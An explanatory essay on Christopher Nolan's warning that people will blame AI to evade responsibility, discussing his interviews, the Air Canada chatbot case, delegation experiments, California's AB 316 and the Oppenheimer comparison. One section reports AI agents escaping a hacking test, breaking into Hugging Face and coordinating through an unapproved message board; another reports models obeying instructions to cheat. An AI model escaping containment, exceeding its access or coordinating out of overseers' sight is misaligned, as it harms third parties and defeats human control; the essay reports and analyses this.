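# Christopher Nolan's warning that people will blame AI to escape responsibility

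## What Nolan said about AI, and when

Christopher Nolan is a British-American film director, best known for *Inception*, *Interstellar*, *Dunkirk* and three Batman films. In 2023 he was promoting *Oppenheimer*, his film about the physicist who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, and journalists kept asking him about artificial intelligence. Nolan saw a real danger in the people who build, sell or use AI, whereas many others that year feared that AI might escape its makers' control. He thought people could treat the technology as a power in its own right and then blame it for what they had done with it, which he called "the abdication of responsibility".

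*Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July 2023, with Cillian Murphy in the title role. Nolan adapted it from *American Prometheus*, a biography of more than 700 pages by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin. The three-hour film about physicists had made nearly $1 billion by November (Andersen, 2023, *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*), and it won the Academy Awards for best picture and best director the following March.

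J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967) built up the physics programme at Berkeley before the war and then directed the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. His team tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. That August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing as many as 200,000 people (Quartz, 2023). After the war Oppenheimer supported an unsuccessful proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He also opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after 19 days of hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore his security clearance, which ended his work for the government. The charge was disloyalty, but Mecklin (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that the records suggest the key reason was his stand on the hydrogen bomb. The US Energy Secretary vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years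 after his death.

### Wired, June 2023

Nolan made his fullest statement about AI, which was also his first of the campaign, in *The Apocalyptic Optimism of Christopher Nolan* (2023), an interview with Maria Streshinsky for *Wired*. The magazine published it online on 20 June and printed it in the July–August issue.

Streshinsky brought up AI. She had recently attended the TED conference in Vancouver, where speaker after speaker on generative AI had mentioned nuclear weapons, and she suggested that Nolan could not have timed his film's release better. He agreed that the bomb was the best analogy for releasing a technology without thinking, though he considered it in a class of its own. They talked about Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats, and she asked whether an AI apocalypse was as unnerving.

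Nolan did not quite answer the question. He said the trouble AI would cause in weapons systems had been obvious for years, but hardly any journalists had paid attention until a chatbot could do a local reporter's job. Streshinsky conceded that some of her colleagues were writing about AI because it might put them out of work. Nolan replied that this was part of the problem, since everybody came to the subject with a partisan view. To him, the issue was simply that companies had used algorithms, and were now using AI, "as a means of evading responsibility for their actions".

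She asked him to say more, and he gave the answer that people have quoted ever since. He said the biggest danger was that "we attribute these godlike characteristics to it and therefore let ourselves off the ..." He meant this for military uses as much as for economic ones, and he compared it to the old human habit of making false idols.

Nolan mentioned a *Los Angeles Times* article that had treated OpenAI's warnings about its own product as a sales pitch, then added that he did feel there was a real danger. He identified that danger as the abdication of responsibility, and said this was just his opinion. He did not say that other dangers were imaginary.

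When Streshinsky brought up disinformation and lost jobs, Nolan said that AI could still be a very powerful tool and that he was optimistic about it ("I really am"). His optimism depended on people continuing to see AI as a tool, so that whoever uses it stays responsible for the result. He expected "huge problems" if the law gave AI the status of a person, as it once did with corporations.

She also asked whether he saw anything wonderful in AI for filmmaking. "Oh definitely", he said. He called the kind of machine learning used in deepfakes an extraordinary step forward for visual effects, and said it could do a lot for sound. He expected that systems trained on huge numbers of real images would eventually help build environments, down to a doorway or a window, because they would hold data on how light behaves on different materials. He acknowledged that this raised serious questions about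 artists' rights. He still shoots on film himself, and his example of good digital work was painting out the safety wires after a dangerous stunt.

### The New York panel, July 2023

Nolan's most widely reported remarks on AI came from a panel discussion after a preview at the Whitby Hotel in New York. Chuck Todd, then the host of NBC's *Meet the Press*, moderated. The other panelists were Kai Bird, the physicists Kip Thorne and Carlo Rovelli, and Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos.

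Outlets disagree about the date of the panel. Quartz gives 17 July, but an NBC News notice from Friday 14 July 2023 said that weekend's programme would include excerpts from a panel on Saturday, which was 15 July, the eve of the Trinity anniversary. The Verge's report, *Christopher Nolan wants Oppenheimer to be a cautionary tale for Silicon Valley* (2023), also fits 15 July, since it is dated 16 July and says the screening was "yesterday".

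Todd asked what Nolan hoped Silicon Valley would learn from the film. Nolan's answer was accountability, which means that an identifiable person answers for an outcome and faces the consequences. Returning to a word he had criticized in *Wired*, he said that for 15 years companies had been "bandying about words like 'algorithm'" without knowing what they meant mathematically, because they did not want to take responsibility for what the algorithm did.

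Nolan was criticizing film executives at least as much as engineers, though readers of The Verge would have thought he meant only technology firms. Variety's report, reprinted as *Hollywood 2023* (2023), has a fuller wording in which the people avoiding responsibility are "people in my business". Hollywood's actors had just joined its writers on strike, with AI among the main disputes, and Nolan tied those disputes to the same principle, that whoever innovates with technology has to maintain accountability.

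Then he applied the point to AI and called the prospect terrifying. He said AI systems were moving into defence and would eventually be in charge of nuclear weapons. His warning was about people escaping responsibility, not about machines starting a war. If society lets anyone claim that the AI is "a separate entity" from the person who programs it or puts it to use, he said, "then we're doomed". The separate-entity claim is that the system acted on its own, so its maker or user is not answerable. In *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*, Weiss also reports that Nolan said at the same event that AI was already a very powerful tool for visual effects, which he evidently didn't see as conflicting with his warning.

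The phrase "Oppenheimer moment," which made the headlines, came up when Todd asked Nolan whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as physics advanced. Nolan said he hoped so, and gave an example. The leading AI researchers he talked to "literally refer to this" as their Oppenheimer moment, the point at which the inventors of a powerful technology face its consequences. He said they were looking to history to ask what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended effects. He did not name the researchers. When Todd asked whether Silicon Valley was really thinking that way, Nolan said, "They say that they do," and chuckled.

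Rolling Stone UK nevertheless ran the story as "Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'", and other outlets framed it similarly. This conflates Nolan's own claim, that companies and users will hide behind AI unless others hold them to account, with his report, based on a conversation, that some researchers have been worrying about their duties. Either could be true without the other. A researcher might worry about their duties while their employer's lawyers insist that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. Anyone can examine the claim about accountability on its merits, but the report about researchers depends on unnamed people and on Nolan's memory of what they told him.

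### The rest of 2023

On 17 July the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an interview with Nolan that Mecklin had recorded in May. AI does not come up in it, but Nolan does discuss why he made *Oppenheimer*. He said, "I don't make films to send a message", and explained that the story fascinated him. Later in the interview he qualified this, saying that reminding people of the unique danger of nuclear weapons was certainly part of the intention. He said nothing similar about AI, then or afterwards. He drew the lesson for Silicon Valley when Todd asked him for one, and it would be a mistake to treat the film as a parable he wrote about AI.

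The news agency AFP carried an interview on 20 July, the day before the film opened. In the text that Prothom Alo printed, Nolan traced much of the anguish people feel about technology back to Oppenheimer. He described Los Alamos as "the ultimate expression of science", a thoroughly positive thing that had the worst possible consequences. Murphy spoke more bluntly about the present, saying, "That was a moment in history. This is one too."

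On 14 August, Nolan repeated what had become a stock line about researchers on *Fresh Air*, the interview programme of the American public broadcaster NPR. He said that "a lot of the researchers in AI" talked about their Oppenheimer moment (Michigan Public, 2023). He had given Fox News a version of the line in July, about the duties of "people who create technology". The wording varied slightly, but he always attributed the comparison to the researchers.

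That autumn Nolan went to Washington to collect an award from the Federation of American Scientists, whose founders include Oppenheimer. Onstage he sparred briefly with Republican Senator Todd Young about regulating AI. The next day Andersen interviewed him for *The Atlantic* and asked why a director so interested in technology and consciousness had never made a film about AI. Nolan pointed to his brother Jonathan's television series *Westworld* and *Person of Interest*, and said that Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* had more or less covered the subject. He repeated that his films are not didactic.

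### As president of the directors' union

Nolan became president of the Directors Guild of America, the union of film and television directors, in September 2025. His first contract talks as president ended in a tentative four-year deal on 9 June 2026 (Associated Press, *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers*, 2026). In the guild's announcement (DGA, 2026), he listed its three priorities as the health plan, jobs, and keeping members secure as AI affects the industry.

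He now talks about AI partly as a negotiator, and about money. *Christopher Nolan Says Directors Aren't Entirely Protected Against AI* (2026) quotes him telling the trade publication Deadline in February that directors had excellent protections, "but that's not enough"; they also needed a voice in how the tool is used. He explained that directors generally do not own the copyright in their films, but their residuals (the payments they get when a film is reused) depend on what the owners earn from it. By November he was demanding that the studios defend those copyrights. In *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* (Lindsay, 2026), he said that only the studios can do this, because they hold the copyrights, and that the guild was "very focused" on holding them to account for it. He had also talked about accountability in 2023, but applied the idea much more broadly. He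 complained then that everybody had a partisan view of AI. As head of a union, he now has one because of his job, which does not make him wrong but is relevant when weighing his claims.

Nolan spoke more broadly about AI in July 2026, during the release of his next film, *The Odyssey*. *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that he thought AI was arriving at a bad moment for Hollywood, with young audiences rejecting it. The Guardian's *Christopher Nolan says people 'disdain' AI* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI replacing humans "nonsense" and thought big films shot mostly on location would survive it.

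The best-known of these remarks came from an interview with the French journalist Hugo Travers, who publishes on YouTube as HugoDécrypte. Kwon (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, dates the interview to 19 July. Travers drew on the film to ask whether AI might be like the wooden horse that the Greeks left at Troy as a gift, with soldiers hidden inside. People might welcome AI into their daily lives, he suggested, and then watch it turn into something darker. Nolan laughed and said that AI was "a Trojan horse that everybody knows the Greeks are inside", and that the horse was made of glass.

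Nolan then said, according to the transcript in GamesRadar+'s *As several AI versions of The Odyssey emerge* (2026), that he had never seen the public so completely reject a technology that was advancing so fast. He gave little evidence for this, mainly that people his children's age call AI videos "slop". He thought the reaction was healthy. He said technology would always bring great gifts, but that people would get the best out of it by being sceptical of both the gifts and "the motives of the people giving it to us". Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, notes that Nolan did not say what was inside the Trojan horse.

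Much of this matches what Nolan said in 2023. He still thinks AI can do good, and he is still suspicious of people rather than machines. But in 2023 he wanted companies and users to answer for what their systems had done, and by 2026 he was also asking why companies were offering those systems at all. He has also become more hopeful about the public. He had warned *Wired* that people might be overawed by AI and so let its owners escape blame, but the young people he praised to Travers are not overawed at all. He did not discuss whether laughing at a bad video makes anyone more likely to hold a company to account.

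## How treating AI as all-powerful can excuse people

Nolan's core argument, as he told Streshinsky in the *Wired* interview, is that if people endorse the idea of an all-powerful AI, they also endorse the idea that it can relieve them of responsibility for their actions, "militarily, socioeconomically, whatever". He was speaking off the cuff and left out the steps in between, which seem to be these. Someone describes an AI system as all-powerful, or at least as an agent in its own right. When the system does harm, people blame it and excuse whoever built, sold or used it. Those builders, sellers and users expect to be excused again, so they take less care.

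### What the argument needs

The word "responsible" has at least three meanings here, which are easily confused. Causal responsibility means bringing something about, as ice on a pavement does when someone slips on it and falls. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which usually requires that a person knew or should have known what might happen and could have prevented it. Legal responsibility means that a court can make someone pay for a harm or change their conduct. People who are legally responsible are often also to blame, but not always. For example, an employer generally has to pay for damage that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

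An AI system may well be responsible for a harm in the causal sense, but that alone doesn't excuse the people behind it. They are excused only if they had so little knowledge or control that it would be unfair to blame them, and nobody can establish that just by showing that the system caused the harm. If a dog bites a postman, the owner may still be to blame for leaving the gate open. People who make the separate-entity claim treat the AI's causal role as if it settled whether the people behind the system are to blame.

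Nolan also conflates calling AI powerful with calling it independent. A company can call even a very stupid chatbot a separate entity, and a godlike system can still have an owner. Only the claim of independence helps a company excuse itself. Calling the product powerful, if anything, weakens the excuse, because a company that has told customers its product can do almost anything will struggle to say later that it never imagined the product doing harm.

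People who are careful because they fear blame or lawsuits would take less care if they could blame AI instead. But an engineer who tests her system because she would be ashamed of a bad one has no reason to stop.

### False idols and corporations

Nolan compared AI to a false idol, telling Streshinsky that people make something in their own image and then claim godlike powers for having made it. In his version, the makers take the glory as well as escaping the blame. The comparison fits the excuse well because an idol has no will of its own. Someone carved it, and a priest who claims to speak for it is giving his own orders. The comparison fits less well if a system does things that neither its maker nor its user wanted.

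Nolan based his warning against giving AI the legal status of a human being on a comparison with corporations. The law treats corporations as legal persons, which is a narrower status. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and be sued, while its shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. That limit presumably worries Nolan because it lets people profit from a business without answering for all its debts.

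But corporate personhood also makes it easier to hold someone to account. An injured customer can sue the company without working out which employee made the mistake, and the company has money to pay damages. An AI system with legal personhood but no property couldn't pay damages, and people and companies with money could use it to avoid liability. So Nolan's worry about AI seems sound, although corporations are a more mixed precedent than he suggested.

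### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) comes closer than any other case to testing the separate-entity claim. The facts below are from the decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, under which the airline did not accept claims after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the refund on 17 November. After further emails, an Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had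 used "misleading words". The employee said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused to pay the refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that it made no difference whether a customer got information from a static page or a chatbot.

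Rivers then had to decide whether the airline had been careless, which in law is a separate question. He found that it owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. With interest and fees, the total came to $812.02. (The decision contains two slips of $10 in its sums, both against Moffatt, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

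The description of the chatbot as a separate being is Rivers's phrase, though people usually tell the story as if the airline had made that claim. The BBC reported it that way, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes the BBC. Air Canada's actual argument would have applied equally to a human clerk, and nobody in the case seems to have thought that the chatbot was powerful or even clever. The airline made the excuse without the awe that Nolan thought would produce it.

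It is somewhat reassuring that the excuse also failed completely once someone examined it. But Moffatt argued the case without a lawyer, over a few hundred dollars, and got the money 15 months after the flight. Many customers would have given up after the first refusal, and a company can still save money with an argument that always loses before a tribunal if few customers go to one.

### Do people behave worse when a machine does the work?

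Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments to test whether the chance to hide behind a machine changes how people behave, and published them in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They reasoned that people avoid cheating partly because they do not like to see themselves as cheats, so cheating should bother them less if they can get a machine to do it without quite telling it to.

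In the first study, 597 participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six always paid the most. Some reported their own rolls. The rest had a machine report for them, and the researchers assigned them one of three ways to instruct it. One group wrote explicit rules, such as what to report for a roll of two. Another chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, which could be honest, somewhat dishonest or all sixes. The third set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

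About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose examples, and about 15% among those who used the dial. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the honesty rates among those who did were nearly the same.

These large effects support Nolan's view that people take less care when something else appears to be acting, but not his explanation that they treat AI as a god, because nobody thinks of a dial that way. The dial let participants be vague, so they could avoid spelling out the dishonest part, even to themselves.

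Some other results go against Nolan more directly. The researchers expected more people to delegate when they could give vaguer instructions, but about half delegated whichever method they had, so participants do not seem to have been looking for a way to avoid responsibility. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a similar experiment with taxes, there was a difference, but it was tiny. On average, people told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and told humans to declare 85.0%.

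The bigger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. More importantly, a human subordinate may refuse a dishonest order, and a company that replaces the subordinate with software loses that check, even if it never blames the software.

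Köbis and colleagues measured cheating, but an older experiment they cite, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), measured blame. Participants could divide some money fairly or unfairly, or let someone else decide, and those who lost out could punish the others. After an unfair split, they punished the person who had made the choice more than the person who had delegated it. So people can shed blame by delegating, at least to another human. Neither experiment shows whether they shed more blame when they delegate to a machine that seems to have a mind, and Nolan's point about godlike characteristics depends on that being true.

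### California's answer

California has tried to address the excuse of blaming AI by law. State Assembly member Maggy Krell introduced the bill, AB 316, and the governor signed it in October 2025. Her office quoted her in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) as pointing to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

The law applies when someone sues a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed them. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The barred argument is the separate-entity claim almost word for word.

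Under the bill, the defendant can still use any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and argue that some other person or company was at fault. Technet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding this kind of evidence. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The person suing still has to prove as much as before.

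Under AB 316, Air Canada could not have argued that the chatbot acted by itself. It could still have argued that it tested the chatbot properly, that Moffatt should have followed the link, or that the software supplier made the mistake. Some of those arguments might be good, and a fair law has to allow them, but a company trying to avoid paying would probably have preferred them anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which a defendant had won by blaming an autonomous AI, so AB 316 mostly rules out a defense before anyone has won with it. The committee argued for doing this early because people who might have to pay for harm take more care to prevent it, while immunity makes them careless. This is a legal version of the last step in Nolan's argument, and the committee offered it as a principle, without data.

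### When nobody could have known

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that the excuse is sometimes valid. In a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, he started from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know what it will do. A machine that keeps learning breaks this condition, because its maker did not write the rules it ends up following and its operator cannot predict them. Matthias argued that if such a machine hurts someone, it may be unjust to blame anybody. He concluded that society must either live with that gap or give up such machines, and he thought giving them up was unrealistic.

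On this view, someone who says "I could not have known" may be telling the truth. For example, an officer who has half a minute to approve a target picked by a system, and no way to check it, has little control. Nolan's rule that whoever wields the tool is responsible would be harsh on the officer, and it might also suit whoever bought the system, because the blame would fall on the officer.

A company that cannot predict what its AI system will do on a given day can still know that the system will sometimes do things nobody predicted. Releasing it anyway is a choice, and people can fairly ask what precautions the company took. The law can also make whoever profits from a risky activity pay for its accidents without proof of fault. AB 316 does not do this, so an injured person in California could still get no compensation if no one was at fault.

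The gap should also shrink with experience. The maker may honestly be surprised the first time a kind of failure occurs, but surprise is a weak defence by the tenth time.

### When the AI really did act on its own

AI systems now do things nobody told them to do, which is the harder objection for Nolan. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company.

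*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports what outside investigators found during six days at OpenAI. Agents had used a message board that OpenAI had not approved to coordinate an attack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary of the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026).

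The agents would still have broken in if every journalist had called them "software tools", so the problem isn't only how people talk about AI. Nolan wanted people to keep viewing AI as a tool whose user stays responsible, but the word "tool" poorly describes something that leaves the test it was put in and attacks a third party.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 shows that Nolan's demand for responsibility does not depend on the word. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the company had misled the public and knowingly developed dangerous models without proper safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. Bonta did not deny that the agents had acted without orders, but he said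 OpenAI had built them, tested them without adequate monitoring and failed to contain them. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he told reporters, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, writes that the complaint also attacks the story of a "rogue" agent as self-serving science fiction that lets OpenAI disclaim preventable harm. This is close to Nolan's warning. The criticism is a little unfair, since the agents did go beyond their instructions, but the state's case depends on whether the break-in was foreseeable. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta called it "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80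 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is right, the incidents that show how independent the agents were also gave the company reason to expect trouble, at least by the time of the later ones.

OpenAI's public response spread the blame to its competitors rather than to the AI. A spokesman told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and listed the reports and safeguards the company had produced since July. That argument may be awkward in court, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab has identified it. The court has not decided any of this yet.

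People can be accountable for an agent that acts on its own. Its autonomy bears on what caused an outcome, but accountability depends on who set it going, what they knew and what they did about it. Nolan made accountability depend on calling AI a tool, and so, in a way, did Rivers when he treated the chatbot as just another part of a website. AB 316 takes a sounder approach, because it defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" (Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*) and bars people from using that autonomy as an excuse, whatever its level.

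This doesn't prove Nolan's claim that the excuse is the biggest danger. Holding companies to account makes them pay for harm afterwards, and the prospect of paying makes them more careful. But a harm can be too large for any company to pay for, and a company that knows it is answerable can still fail to control what it has built. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face six months after AB 316 took effect.

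## The comparison with the atomic scientists

Lawsuits mostly deal with harm after it happens, whereas Oppenheimer spent the years after the war trying to prevent it. Nolan drew a pessimistic lesson from how that effort turned out.

### Oppenheimer after the bomb

In early 1946 Oppenheimer took the lead in writing the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for international control of atomic energy. He thought that inspecting national nuclear programmes would never be enough, because a country could use much the same plants for power and for bombs. The report proposed instead that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If a country then started mining uranium on its own, that alone would show it was breaking the agreement. The version that the United States took to the United Nations that June added penalties that no country could veto, and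 the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Two months later the scientific committee that Oppenheimer chaired advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead anyway. Oppenheimer began giving speeches about "candor", a word Nolan picked out when he talked to Streshinsky. In Nolan's paraphrase, Oppenheimer told audiences that he wished he could share what he knew but couldn't, and that if they knew it they would see why everyone had to share information.

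In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy. As Mecklin recounts, President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between the physicist and secret data, and Oppenheimer challenged the suspension of his clearance. The hearing board found him loyal but still voted two to one against him. Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary who vacated the 1954 decision in 2022, said the commission had broken its own regulations and later evidence had only confirmed his loyalty.

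Nolan draws the lesson that Oppenheimer "tried to work from within the establishment", was practical about it, and "still got crushed". Oppenheimer believed that scientists had to work out how to regulate the power they had released. Nolan told Streshinsky that this was "never going to be allowed to happen".

That is a lot to conclude from one man, and it doesn't fit the heads of AI companies well. The government could end Oppenheimer's influence by withdrawing his security clearance, because he didn't own the weapons he had helped build. The chief executive of an AI company runs the company that owns the models. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability, which sounds a little like Truman's irritation with Oppenheimer, but those leaders kept their companies. A safety researcher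 at one of those companies is probably a closer parallel, because the employer can end the researcher's access to the dangerous work.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Nolan thinks the physicists had an excuse that AI's makers lack. He told Streshinsky they kept explaining to the government that the splitting of the atom was a fact of nature, which they hadn't created and couldn't hide, so it was going to happen. He thought anyone would be "very hard-pressed" to make this argument about AI, though he was sure some people would try.

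Even the physicists could only partly excuse themselves by saying that fission was a fact of nature, because somebody still had to decide to build a bomb. They could fairly say that physicists elsewhere would make the same discovery. AI companies make many more of the decisions themselves, including what data to train a model on, how to test it and whether to release it, so they can hardly claim to have uncovered something that was already there.

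AI developers can still claim that powerful AI will be built anyway, an argument that has nothing to do with nature. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes the AI company Anthropic calling its existence a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. People who reason this way at least admit that they chose to build. But their prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more or less concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards safer practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

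In the rest of the essay, Amodei plainly accepts the kind of responsibility Nolan asks for. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster, and says the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. He adds that the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If Amodei is wrong about this, care in building AI isn't enough, and its makers have to answer for deciding to build it at all.

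Nolan also found some reassurance in how hard it is to make an atomic bomb. He remembered reading that roughly 500,000 Americans had worked on the first one, and said a programme on that scale is still easy to spot. He didn't think any of this applied to AI.

He was only half right. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that a government can count and stop at the border, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls. A finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so it is much harder to control. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, which people can download and alter until few safeguards remain.

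A satellite can photograph a uranium plant, but the makers of an AI model are often the only people who know how carefully it was trained or what went wrong in testing. They therefore have more of a duty to tell others than the physicists had. They are also freer to do it, because AI companies keep many of their secrets for commercial reasons, whereas Oppenheimer would have committed a crime by telling the public what he knew about the hydrogen bomb. AI researchers also know what they are working on, so they lack the strong excuse of most of the 500,000 Manhattan Project workers, who had no idea what they were making.

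Finally, Nolan put the bomb in a class of its own among technologies that have endangered the world. A bomb has one purpose, so nobody who builds one can claim to be surprised when it kills people. AI has many uses, most of them harmless, and its makers can't foresee them all, so more of the responsibility falls on whoever uses it. Amodei has also made a milder comparison, writing in June 2026 that the best analogy for now was to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Under that comparison AI's makers still bear some responsibility, just as aircraft manufacturers answer for their crashes even though aeroplanes are useful.

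### Are companies sincere when they ask for rules?

When Streshinsky mentioned calls for a governing body for AI, perhaps an international agency, Nolan said the technology companies were using "the oldest political trick in the book." He pointed to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had been asking for regulation for years, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had done the same before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He said the companies know that elected officials can't possibly understand the issues, and he thought it "very disingenuous" for today's inventors to say that they need regulation. He didn't think Silicon Valley was evil, and blamed a system that encourages companies to get around governments.

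This is an odd complaint from an admirer of Oppenheimer, who also asked for regulation, by an international agency. The difference is presumably that Oppenheimer had nothing to sell. He also had a detailed plan, and his later advice ended his career. A chief executive who asks for "regulation" in general and keeps selling the product has handed the problem to legislators he may not expect to solve it. That would be the abdication Nolan warned about, but it depends on what the executive asks for and does in the meantime, which Nolan didn't discuss.

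Nolan's argument also makes it hard to see who could hold anyone to account, if legislators can't understand AI and nobody can trust its makers to shape the rules. He was probably too gloomy about legislators. Few members of Congress could explain how a jet engine works, but they can set up an agency and hire people who can. Judges handle technical cases by hearing experts from both sides. But there are few experts who understand the newest models and don't depend on AI companies for access or their next job.

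Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 are a good test of Nolan's charge because they are much more specific than a general plea. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with nearly as much access as employees. He also wants to slow the use of AI to improve AI by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Under his proposals, the government could also block a company from training or releasing a model.

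David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, and that they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. An audit that costs a large company almost nothing relative to its revenue could indeed ruin a start-up, so the large company may gain from a rule that costs it money if it costs competitors more.

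Lawmakers usually deal with this by exempting anyone below a certain size. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations because it would cover smaller developers. That may be a good reason to raise the threshold, but it is a weak reason to have no law. In August, Sacks had attacked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing need not lead to regulatory capture.

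Sacks's alternative is close to Nolan's view. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says that developers are responsible for making their technology safe. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability should discipline them, rather than a system of approvals. Amodei agrees about liability up to a point. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that new rules should not weaken it and that "simply complying" with them should not protect a company from being sued. But he doesn't think lawsuits are enough. His support for liability counts in his favour, because a company that wanted regulation as an excuse would surely ask for immunity in return for obeying it.

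Anthropic's conduct is more mixed. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security. But it adopted a waiting period of 14 days for itself, not 60 to 90. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it, and that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. He now says federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. However, a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than nothing.

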